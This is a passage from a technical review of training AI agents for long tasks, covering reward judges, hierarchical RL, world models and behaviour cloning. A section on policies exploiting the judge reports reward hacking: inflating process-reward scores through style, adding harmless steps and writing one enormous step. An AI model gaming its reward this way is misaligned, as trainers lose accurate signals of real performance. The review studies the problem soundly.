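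One remedy is to let the final reward decide the overall direction of each update and use the teacher only to divide the credit. *SIPO* (2026) does this with two versions of the self-teacher, each shown the correct answer and mistakes from other attempts. It uses the difference between their scores, so biases common to both should largely cancel. *What and When to Distill* (May 2026) observed that researchers had studied combinations of distillation and rewards mainly on simple reasoning tasks. *AgentOPSD* (2026) has since applied teacher feedback to whole turns of an agent's work, but there is still little evidence on long tasks.

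### When the policy exploits the judge

A learned reward model makes mistakes, and training a policy on its scores tends to reinforce outputs that exploit them. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested this by training policies only on the scores of process reward models. The scores became nearly perfect while the share of correct answers stagnated. Changes in style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

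Some of this comes from how trainers combine the scores. Suppose a judge scores three steps 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and the second contains a mistake. The scores add up to 2.0, and the policy can raise the sum to 2.9 by adding another harmless step. *Stop Summation* (2025) uses the lowest score instead, here 0.2, which improves only if the policy fixes the mistake. Training collapsed almost at once with sums but worked with the lowest score, though the policy still found ways to cheat later. Other details of the calculation can also lead to cheating. According to *Logs of PURE*, when the researchers compared each step with an average over steps, the policy came to favour answers with fewer steps and ended up writing a single enormous step.

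Checking some of the final answers as well improved results further. Cheng, Li and colleagues, who developed the lowest-score method, report the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks. It was 49.3% with process rewards alone, 48.3% with checked answers alone and 53.3% with both. The combined version had correct answers for only 800 of its 8,000 training problems. Its accuracy was lower both with 80 answers (48.3%) and with all 8,000 (50.9%).

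Even rewards that don't come from a learned judge can do harm if they are weighted too heavily. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues gave a high weight to their rewards from sampled completions, and accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. The rewards still pointed in the right direction by the researchers' measure, so the researchers suspect that training had optimized the policy too strongly for them.

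Checked outcomes are therefore still useful when a step judge does most of the grading. If the 10% share also worked for month-long projects, trainers could skip the final result for nine attempts in ten. Results for the remaining tenth would still take a month, and trainers would need enough of them, early enough, to notice when the policy had begun to exploit the judge's errors.

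## Splitting long tasks into shorter ones

Long projects usually have stages, and a trainer who can judge each stage separately gets some feedback long before the project ends. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* builds this division into stages into the agent. A high-level policy periodically chooses what to do next, and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions.

### Options and subgoals

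Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out the best-known version of this technique in 1999. Their agent chooses among *options*, each a small policy with a rule for when to stop, such as "walk to the door, and stop on reaching it". Carrying out a whole option counts as a single decision for the high-level policy.

Other systems use *subgoals*. The high-level policy picks a situation to reach, such as a position in a maze, and a single low-level policy learns to reach any situation it picks. In the simplest arrangement, the high-level policy picks a new subgoal every k steps and learns from the sum of the task's rewards over those steps. The low-level policy gets a reward at every step for being close to the subgoal, so it has feedback even when the task gives none.

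Suppose a task takes 10,000 steps and k is 100, so the high-level policy makes 100 decisions and each subtask lasts 100 steps. In the button task, the number of episodes needed was about four times the number of presses, so 10,000 presses would take about 40,000 episodes. If each block of 100 presses had its own score, about 400 episodes would be enough. A high-level policy with 100 decisions of similar importance would need roughly another 400 once the low-level policy worked reliably. Splitting the task would therefore cut the number of episodes by a factor of about 50. With k at 10, the high-level policy would face 1,000 decisions and need about 4,000 episodes, so the savings depend heavily on k.

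The high-level policy still learns from complete attempts, each of which takes all 10,000 steps. The saving also depends on having useful subgoals, because a low-level policy can score perfectly on a useless one. While the low-level policy is still unreliable, a good subgoal can look bad because the agent failed to reach it.

### Where the benefit came from

*Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether hierarchy helps by making credit assignment easier, as this arithmetic suggests, and found little support for that explanation. It used four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well, while ordinary "flat" agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

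The best hierarchical agent picked a new subgoal every ten steps. Nachum and colleagues first varied the interval used for training while keeping the agent's behavior the same as it gathered experience. Any interval longer than one step worked about equally well. They then trained a flat agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and the hierarchical agent's (30%). With three-step targets for its value estimates, the flat agent matched the hierarchical one on three tasks and came close on the fourth. Apparently, the flat agent could learn the tasks once the hierarchical agent had found the right places to go.

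Finally, they gave flat agents a better way to explore. One agent pursued the task's reward while another headed for random positions, and the two took turns controlling the robot for several steps at a time. This pair had no high-level policy, yet it matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

A random walk shows why holding a course helps so much. An agent that steps left or right at random 10,000 times typically ends up about 100 steps from where it started. If it instead keeps each randomly chosen direction for 100 steps, it typically ends up about 1,000 steps away.

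Nachum and colleagues therefore attribute most of the benefit to exploration, and the rest mainly to multi-step targets, which flat agents can also use. But they tested one robot and an interval of only ten steps, and they supplied the subgoals as positions on the floor. Exploration also can't explain why splitting the policy helped SHARSA with the eight cubes, because SHARSA learned from fixed recordings.

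### Subgoals found inside a sequence model

Few tasks have subgoals as obvious as positions on a floor. Agents that learn their own options often end up with useless ones, such as an option that lasts for the whole task or one that ends after every step.

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025) looked for subgoals inside a network that had learned to predict actions. They trained the network on recordings of agents visiting coloured locations in a set order, both in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings weren't labelled with the agent's current target, but in the grid world the researchers could read it from the network's internal activity.

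They then froze this network and trained a second one to steer it by changing that activity. The second network had access to a whole recording, but training penalised it for passing on more information than needed. It learned to issue instructions that lasted many steps, such as "go to blue", and to change them when the agent's target changed. When the team trained both networks together instead, the second usually issued a single instruction at the start and never changed it.

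The test tasks required longer sequences of locations in new orders, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence. The pretrained network succeeded by chance about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. It still failed after a million episodes, as did the other methods the team compared, but reinforcement learning that chose among the lasting instructions reached a high success rate.

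One of the failed methods also chose instructions but picked a new one at every step. It succeeded fairly often at the start and still didn't improve. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that making fewer, longer decisions helped with credit assignment as well as exploration. This supports the original case for hierarchy better than the 2019 robot experiments do. However, the team built the recordings and the test tasks from the same set of locations, so the data already contained a good way to divide the tasks. Nobody knows yet whether a language model's activity contains equally convenient subgoals for running a project.

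### Language models that write their own subgoals

A language model can also put its subgoals into words. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had a model write at each turn whether it was keeping or changing its subgoal, what the subgoal was, and what action it would take. Training credited each action with the rewards up to the next change of subgoal, plus a value estimate for everything after that. When training the choice of subgoal, it treated all the turns spent on that subgoal as one step.

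On simulated household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way passed an 80% success rate after about 50 updates, while PPO and GRPO took about 140. Part of the improvement came from asking the model to write down its subgoals. The table shows final success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Usual format | Format with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
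| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

The new format lowered the model's performance before training, but after training it accounted for about half of HiPER's 27-point lead over ordinary PPO. The largest gains were on tasks with several dependent parts. On tasks that required finding two objects and putting both away, success rose from 56% with ordinary PPO to 91% with HiPER.

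The model wasn't told which subgoals to use, and it was rewarded only for the finished task. The method therefore cut the number of updates by a factor of 2.8 without shortening the wait for a result. To provide earlier feedback, *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) uses a language model to help define a reward that changes with the current subgoal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes another approach, HICRA, which concentrates training on the tokens a model uses for planning. Its developers had found that reinforcement learning first consolidates a model's routine skills and only then improves its strategy.

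### When a segment leaves out the choice

A cruder way to shorten a task is to cut recordings into fixed-length segments and train on those. In January 2026, Nidadala and Guthi proved in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even with unlimited data.

In their simplest example, an agent chooses left or right at the start. Either way, it then passes through the same row of situations with nothing left to decide. At the end it gets 1 point if it went left and 0 if it went right. Take a row of four situations and segments of three moves that begin just after the choice:

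- Full recording after going left: start, left, 1, 2, 3, 4, reward of 1
- Full recording after going right: start, right, 1, 2, 3, 4, reward of 0
- Training segment in both cases: 1, 2, 3, 4

The segment contains neither the choice nor the reward, so no learning algorithm that sees only these segments can learn that left is better, however many copies it sees.

In another of their examples, only the consequence is hidden from the learner. Suppose an agent can take a point at each of ten steps, but taking any of them leads to a penalty of 100 at the end. Taking all ten gives a total of −90, and taking none gives 0. A learner that scores each segment only by the points inside it will prefer to take them, and more data will make it more certain of that choice.

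The first proof assumes that the segments start too late and that the situations don't record the agent's choice. If the segments covered the start and end of the task, and every situation recorded that choice, TD learning could pass the final reward back from segment to segment. Nidadala and Guthi count hierarchical methods among those at risk, but the proof doesn't cover methods that use value estimates to link segments in this way.

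In real work, short pieces of a long task sometimes don't reveal which early choice was right. A programmer may pick a database in the first week that fails only when the program has a million users. Recordings of single days from the middle of the project won't show which database was right unless the code or notes visible on those days indicate it.

### Building long work from short steps

Splitting can also help a model complete a task far longer than any it trained on. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

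A model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of completing them all. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for one move at a time, and gave each call to the model only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position. For every move they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then

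chance of choosing a wrong move ≈ ((1 − p)/p)³

At 99.9%, this is about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. The researchers also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were signs of confusion. The system, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini, made every move correctly.

Longer tasks need only slightly more votes per move, because the lead an answer needs to win the vote grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call has to produce several moves, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two long sequences of moves rarely match.

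Meyerson and colleagues did no training, so a model doesn't need practice on million-step tasks to complete one. However, they supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They say they tested execution rather than insight, and they leave open whether some important problems can't feasibly be divided this way. In early experiments, they also had models propose ways to divide a problem and vote on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers.

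Trainers can teach a model to reach the results of this slow, divided work more quickly. AlphaGo Zero did this by learning to favour the moves its own searches had selected, a method called *expert iteration*. Each round of training improves the next round of searching. Searching requires predicting where each move leads, either from exact rules or with a learned model.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar loop for questions that have no exact rules. In *amplification*, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. *Distillation* then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. If every question splits into ten, then after six rounds a single answer replaces a million of the original small ones. But each training example needs only ten answers from the current model, plus the person's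 work of splitting the question and combining the answers, so no round requires completing a million-step task.

Mistakes multiply with each round of splitting. If each question is split into ten, 1% of the small answers are wrong, and one wrong answer spoils the result, about 10% of answers are wrong after one round and 63% after two. Voting or checking can prevent much of this when the errors are independent. Neither helps if the person split the question badly, because all the copies then answer the wrong questions.

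### Whether huge software tasks are really many small ones

Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues that some of the most important skills never appear on a to-do list, because people apply them a little at a time throughout the day. A related objection is that the right way to divide a hard task becomes clear only at the end. A researcher may divide a problem into ten sensible pieces, solve nine, and learn from the tenth that the whole approach was wrong.

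In early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set agents to work on two software projects that he estimated would each take a person 3 to 30 years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. They can write tests, fix whatever fails and run the tests again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt gave them an hour or two of written guidance, and had to remind them of their priorities and tell them to keep going.

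In an online exchange about these results, one commenter suggested measuring such tasks by supposing an unlimited supply of people who each work on the project for only a few days. To copy an existing program, a newcomer could pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, make the change and check that nothing else broke. Enough newcomers in succession would finish the job. The commenter thought that the tasks' horizon, measured this way, might be a few days or a week instead of months or a year. A reader of Redwood Research's blog went further and guessed, with low confidence, that most tasks could be split into eight-hour pieces.

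Greenblatt broadly agreed with the commenter and added that his own system mostly works by dividing up tasks. But he thought an AI limited to week-long pieces of work could still speed up AI research a lot. He imagined it matching a team whose members each leave after a week, but which has up to 100 times the labour the project would normally take. He was unsure how much such a team could achieve on the tasks that matter most.

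Another of Greenblatt's tests supports the view that easy delegation explains much of the success. On an AI research problem, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The comparison is imperfect because people had already optimised what the agents were trying to improve. The gap could instead exist because companies can train models more easily on work that is easy to check. But Greenblatt's impression is that agents do far better when they can check their own work than when only the trainer can, and that difference should be small if training were the whole explanation.

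Code that passes every test can still be poor overall. On 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, METR (2025) found that agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't easily usable as it was, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. Greenblatt's agents also wrote low-quality code, though he later found methods that he thinks would have mostly fixed the problem.

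The objection is therefore weaker for software than it first appears, because agents don't need to know the right parts in advance if they can find out within hours that a split is bad and try another. It is much stronger for a business whose plan succeeds or fails after five years. A model could learn most of the daily work from week-long pieces, but it would still need results from whole attempts, or an early estimate good enough to replace them, to learn how to choose the plan.

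## Practising inside a learned model of the world

An agent that can't make thousands of attempts in the real world may be able to make them in a simulator. A programmer can write a simulator for chess because the rules are exact. Where nobody can write down the rules, the agent can learn to predict what its actions lead to and practise on those predictions. Researchers call this kind of learned simulator a *world model*.

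### Sutton's loop

Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described Dyna, a design in which one process works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The agent acts for a while and records what each action led to. It fits a model to those records, practises in the model, and takes the improved policy back to the world, where it reaches new situations and collects records that the model lacked. In a navigation task, a simple version of Dyna simultaneously learned by trial and error, built its model and planned the best routes.

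Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor of 20 steps with a reward at the far end. Under one-step TD learning, the reward's effect takes 20 episodes to reach the first value estimate. A Dyna agent can walk the corridor once and repeat the walk 19 times in its model. It needs a twentieth of the real experience, but it makes 400 updates to its estimates either way. (Going over the recorded steps in reverse order would take fewer updates, with or without a model.)

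### How prediction errors build up

Sutton's overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allowed for world models that are "ofttimes incorrect". Small errors matter because each prediction builds on the last. If every step has the same chance of going wrong and mistakes are never corrected, the chance that an imagined run is still right falls quickly as the run gets longer.

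| Imagined steps | 1% error per step | 0.1% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 86% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Some of the model's errors are harmless, such as a cloud in the wrong place. But training makes others worse, because optimizing a policy for high scores also steers it toward situations where the model wrongly predicts high scores.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on how much a policy's return in the model can differ from its return in reality. The limit grows with the square of the discount horizon. With a horizon of 100 steps, a model error of 1% and rewards between 0 and 1, it allows a gap of 198 points, even for the policy that collected the data. The agent can't earn more than 100 points in total, so in this example the limit rules nothing out.

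Their remedy is to keep the imagined runs, or *rollouts*, short. The agent picks a situation it actually reached, imagines k steps from there, then starts again from another real situation. Dyna is the case where k is 1. In the same example, the part of the limit due to the model's errors falls to 2 points for one-step rollouts and 30 points for 15-step rollouts.

A short rollout doesn't reach the end of a long task, so the agent also needs a value function to estimate the reward after the last imagined step. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers the extreme case where a rollout contains only its starting state and nothing represents the future. The best policy is then to choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Janner and colleagues avoid this by training a value function on the imagined steps with TD learning. Estimates of reward beyond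 the rollout therefore still depend on bootstrapping, and are subject to the errors that Park and colleagues found building up over long chains of estimates.

On simulated robots, the method learned up to ten times faster than methods without a model. A four-legged robot needed 300,000 steps to reach a level that took 3 million with SAC, a standard algorithm. Janner and colleagues also used SAC to train the policy inside their model. On a hopping robot, rollouts that grew from 1 to 15 steps worked best, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Without a model, SAC sped up only slightly when the researchers gave it a similarly high number of updates per real step.

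### Searching ahead without the rules

DeepMind's MuZero searches ahead as AlphaGo Zero did, but with a learned model instead of exact rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

- One turns the recent screens or board positions into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*.
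- Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The last takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and what return to expect.

Before each decision, MuZero uses these functions to explore possible futures, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then acts on the result and learns from it by expert iteration. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and actions, not reproduce the screen, so the model can leave out details that don't affect play.

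MuZero also relies on short predictions and value estimates. Training runs its model only five steps ahead, and its search uses a value estimate at the point where it stops instead of playing out the rest of the game. In Atari, MuZero trains this estimate on a bootstrapped target, which is partly based on later value estimates, while in board games it uses the final result.

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. A version designed to need less data searched old games again with its latest network. After 200 million frames of each Atari game, its median score was 731% of a human tester's, compared with 431% for the best of the compared methods that didn't use a model. In Go, the learned model did as well as the exact rules even when the search ran for 10 seconds, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, more search stopped helping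 at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go.

### Two hours of Atari

An agent trained on 200 million frames plays each game for about 925 hours. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) limited agents to two hours, the same practice time as the human testers had. Under that limit, MuZero's median score was 23% of the human score.

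Ye and colleagues thought that MuZero's model had too little to learn from, because rewards and values are single numbers. Their system, EfficientZero, also compares each predicted hidden state with the one it computes from the next real screen, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. It also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one, because the exact timing of a reward can be hard to predict. In the game Pong, for example, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on which frame the point will be lost.

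| Agent | Play per game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 925 hours | 220% | 96% |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero without the comparison of hidden states | 2 hours | 88% | 34% |

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human tester is 100%. EfficientZero came close to DQN's score with a five-hundredth of the experience. But DQN dates from the mid-2010s, and the gap is smaller against newer methods that have no world model.

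Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, matched EfficientZero's performance in at most a quarter of the computing time. Their agent, BBF, uses a larger network and makes eight updates per real step, where DQN makes one every four steps. It also resets part of its network regularly to avoid overfitting its early experience. BBF learns to predict its own future internal states as an extra training task, but doesn't use those predictions to plan. Much of EfficientZero's saving in real steps may therefore come from learning to predict, which gives a network more to learn from, rather than from planning with the predictions.

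More computation can still raise scores a little. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, November 2026) averaged the value estimates of five BBF networks. The score rose from 84% to 96% of human level on the same two hours of play, with about eight times the computation. Both versions made only two updates per step to save money. World models for games this small can also need little computation. The one in *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) trains in 1.5 hours on a single A100 chip and still scores well.

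### Diamonds without playing the game

Dreamer, a series of agents developed at Google DeepMind, trains its policy on imagined experience instead of searching before every move. A standard test is to collect a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a long series of tools and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first to learn to do this from scratch without human examples. Every agent in the experiment found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second.

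Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent, Dreamer 4, without any play in the real game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play in three phases. First, a network learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The same network then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the network's predictions, starting from moments in the recordings, while a value function estimated the rewards beyond the end of each rollout.

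The resulting policy obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long games and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last tools needed to get a diamond, in 29%. An imitation-only agent built on a pretrained vision and language model made the pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent VPT trained on 270,000 hours of video, about 100 times as much as the new policy, and usually got no further than making sticks.

Dreamer 4 doesn't show that training in imagination is enough on its own for a 20-minute task. Its discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of 333 steps, or 17 seconds, and its world model's context covers only 9.6 seconds. To handle the longer task, Hafner and colleagues divided it into smaller tasks, each with its own reward, and gave the agent a fixed list to follow. The training recordings also showed people doing most of what the agent had to learn.

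### Language models as simulators

An agent that works in text needs a simulator that predicts text, such as the output of a command or the reply of a website. A language model can do this, but it has to keep track of changes that the output may not show. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer but may print nothing. If the simulator loses track of the deletion, a later simulated command will find the file still there.

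For *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team used more than 10 million recorded interactions to train language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including phones, web browsers and command lines. Agents trained in the simulations improved on real tasks, but only when the simulator was given enough detail. On a benchmark covering 32 software applications, ordinary simulated practice lowered an agent's success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. Giving the simulator information about each environment's hidden state and instructions on which difficulties to introduce raised the rate to 36.1%.

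The team also trained agents to search the web inside invented worlds, such as a 2029 smartphone market. Early in training, these agents scored 50.3% on a test of real searches, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. The team, which says the simulator is "not for cost reduction", had told it to leave details out of its search results, so the agents learned to open the pages and read them. Agents trained with the live engine opened fewer pages as training went on. The simulator's advantage therefore came from making practice harder in a way that taught agents to read the pages.

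Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, set out to reduce cost. Their agents write programs for machine-learning competitions, and grading a program normally requires running it, which involves training a model. The researchers had a language model read each program and predict its score instead. They still ran about 10% of the groups of attempts, and used those results to correct the predictions and decide how much to trust them. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants beaten in competitions that the agents hadn't trained on.

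| Source of rewards | Smaller agent | GPU-hours | Larger agent | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs only | 15.2% | 883 | 18.8% | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9% | 269 | 16.1% | 330 |
| Corrected predictions and some real runs | 16.4% | 286 | 21.6% | 349 |

Training on predictions alone saved the most computation but produced worse agents. Yang and colleagues prove that if the predictions are consistently biased, their guarantee includes an error that further training cannot remove. Adding a small supply of real results shrinks that error over time and takes less than 7% more computation than using predictions alone.

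### What imagined practice costs

Computation fell by a factor of three to four in this case because the real environment was itself a computer doing heavy work. Most environments don't do heavy computation. A robot arm or a customer uses hardly any, so replacing it with a simulator increases the total.

Janner and colleagues' method trained a four-legged robot with a tenth of the real experience SAC needed, 300,000 steps instead of 3 million. It made 20 to 40 updates per real step, or 6 to 12 million in total. If SAC made one update per step, their method made two to four times as many updates, and it also had to train and run the model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports a similar tradeoff for language agents. In one experiment, training on 1,000 trajectories written by a world model worked as well as training on 1,000 real ones. That saves real attempts, but the agent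 has just as much to process.

In Cotra's formula, running an agent for one subjective second takes the same amount of computation in the world as in a simulation, but the simulation also needs computation to run the simulator. Cotra expected this additional computation to be small, but for language agents it can exceed the computation needed to run the agent. The larger Qwen simulator uses 17 billion parameters for each token, while the agent it trained uses 3 billion.

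A world model's largest potential saving is in calendar time. If practice inside it ran at 1,000 times human speed, the 1,000 successive updates on year-long attempts in Cotra's example would take one year instead of 1,000, which could determine whether such training is possible.

A world model lowers the computation in a forecast like Cotra's only if it reduces the total practice the agent needs, both real and imagined. Short rollouts may do this by giving useful feedback after a few steps, but that feedback depends on the value function. A forecaster who has already shortened the horizon H to account for value estimates would therefore count the same effect twice by shortening it again for the rollouts.

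### Where the long records are missing

A world model also has to learn from data. When Hafner and colleagues left out all video of the Nether, a lava-filled underworld in Minecraft, their model predicted it poorly. When they included the video but not the players' actions there, its predictions recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy that those actions would have added. The model could learn most of what it needed from video alone, but someone had to play in the Nether to produce that video.

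Companies produce many short-range records but few long-range ones. A thousand companies followed for five years provide 260,000 company-weeks, from which a simulator might learn how customers react to a price rise, but only 1,000 examples of how a five-year plan turns out, each in a different market. Chaining weekly predictions doesn't solve this, since with a 1% chance of error each week, a five-year rollout stays right about 7% of the time. Ending the rollout early with a value estimate doesn't either, because the estimate has to be learned from the same 1,000 outcomes. Long-range records are even scarcer in politics. A country that votes every four years holds 20 national elections in 80 years, and the early ones are little help in predicting how people vote now.

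Yang and colleagues' method requires that the result be predictable from what the agent produced, and that some real results keep arriving. A program for a data competition meets both conditions. A drug trial often fails the first, because nobody can tell from the design how patients will respond. The method then gives more weight to real runs and moves back towards ordinary training, which protects the agent from bad predictions but gives up the time the method would have saved.

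Agents can learn some skills without an accurate simulator. The search agents learned from invented facts because looking things up works much the same way whatever the facts are. An agent could likewise learn to read accounts or chase a late payment in an invented company, but it couldn't learn which strategies succeed, because the simulator would have made up the customers' responses.

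## Pretraining on records of human work

People have learned from real customers which strategies tend to work, and records of their work reflect some of that knowledge. A shopkeeper who orders umbrellas in August may be relying on ten years of autumn sales. A model that learns to predict the order gets feedback immediately, because the record contains the answer, so the model's developer doesn't have to repeat the shopkeeper's ten years of waiting.

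This kind of training is called *behaviour cloning*. The model is given a recorded situation and assigns a probability to each possible action, and training raises the probability of the action the person took. Pretraining a language model on text works the same way, with words as the actions. Because the model gets feedback on every action, the feedback horizon is one step, however long the task is. An hour of Minecraft at 20 actions a second provides 72,000 pieces of feedback, while checking only whether the player found a diamond provides one.

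### How copying errors grow with length

A clone's mistakes can lead it into situations the person never faced, where it has nothing to copy. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors compound, with a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a clone earns a point per step, makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps, and earns nothing after its first mistake. It loses half a point on average on a 100-step task and about 48 points on a 1,000-step task. The longer task has ten times as many chances for a mistake, and each mistake ruins about ten times as many steps. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes while gradually passing control from the expert to the learner. This requires an expert to be available during training, so it can't be done with old records alone.

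Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can avoid this growth without an expert on call. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that

loss ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

where R is the most reward an episode can give, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from, n is the number of recorded episodes, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The length of the task, T, doesn't appear. With R at 1, a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, 1,400 recordings keep the loss below 0.1, whether each recording lasts a hundred steps or a hundred thousand.

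The result depends on the *log loss*, which language models already use. It penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each recorded action. The penalties add up over an episode, so a model with a low total must give the whole recording a high probability. Foster and colleagues show that this limits the share of episodes in which the clone departs from the expert at any point. If it departs in 1% of episodes, it loses at most 1% of the maximum reward, even if it earns nothing in those episodes.

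The table shows how the number of recordings needed for a fixed loss grows with T under different conditions.

| Rules and expert | Total reward capped | Up to one point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules at every step, predictable expert | No growth | T |
| Separate rules for each step, predictable expert | T | T² |
| Same rules at every step, partly random expert | No growth | T² |

A partly random expert is also harder to copy closely, since halving the clone's loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss did not grow with task length once the researchers scaled the rewards to a fixed total. Results for small language models were similar but less clear.

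The theorem assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proved that without this assumption, the loss from next-token prediction can again grow with length, relative to the best policy the model could represent. A more robust version limits the growth to roughly a factor of T, and no similar method can do better. No network copies a person perfectly, so the loss from cloning long human records probably grows somewhat with length. The theory also compares the clone only with the person it copies, so even a perfect clone of a mediocre manager would manage no better than the original.

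### Learning Minecraft from videos

Online videos of Minecraft show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so a model trained to imitate the player has no actions to copy. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI had contractors play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. The team used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting what a player will do next. They then collected 270,000 hours of online video, kept about 70,000 suitable hours, and labelled the actions with this network. Another network learned to play from the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

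The clone played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour while the contractors made 5.44. But it was a much better starting point for reinforcement learning than a random network. The goal was to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. Each episode lasted ten minutes, and the agent earned a reward for every item it obtained along the way.

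| Starting point | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random network | Almost no reward; never reliably collected wood |
| Clone of the videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces, but never smelted iron |
| Clone trained further on videos of the early game | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%. The random network failed because collecting a single log requires holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. An agent that presses it half the time at random does this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. The clone of all the videos was trained on footage of people smelting iron, but Baker and colleagues think it was too unlikely to smelt iron itself for practice to reinforce the skill.

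This experiment doesn't show how many episodes the videos saved, because the random network never got far enough for a comparison. Practice still took 1.3 million episodes, or about 25 years of play. The item rewards also gave the agent feedback long before the end of an episode. Without a penalty for departing from the clone, progress stopped after 100,000 episodes, probably because the agent forgot later skills while it was still practising the early ones. AlphaStar also did much better when its training kept it close to human play. Dreamer later found diamonds without any human examples, so recordings aren't necessary for learning a task of about this length.

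### How pretraining affects later practice

Pretraining can greatly reduce the number of long attempts that all fail and so teach an agent nothing. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a number γ to measure how well a clone (a model trained to imitate an expert) covers the expert's actions. To try an action the expert might take, the clone needs about 1/γ times as many samples as the expert would. Small gaps in coverage matter much more on long tasks because they multiply from one decision to the next, as in the lock with 20 presses.

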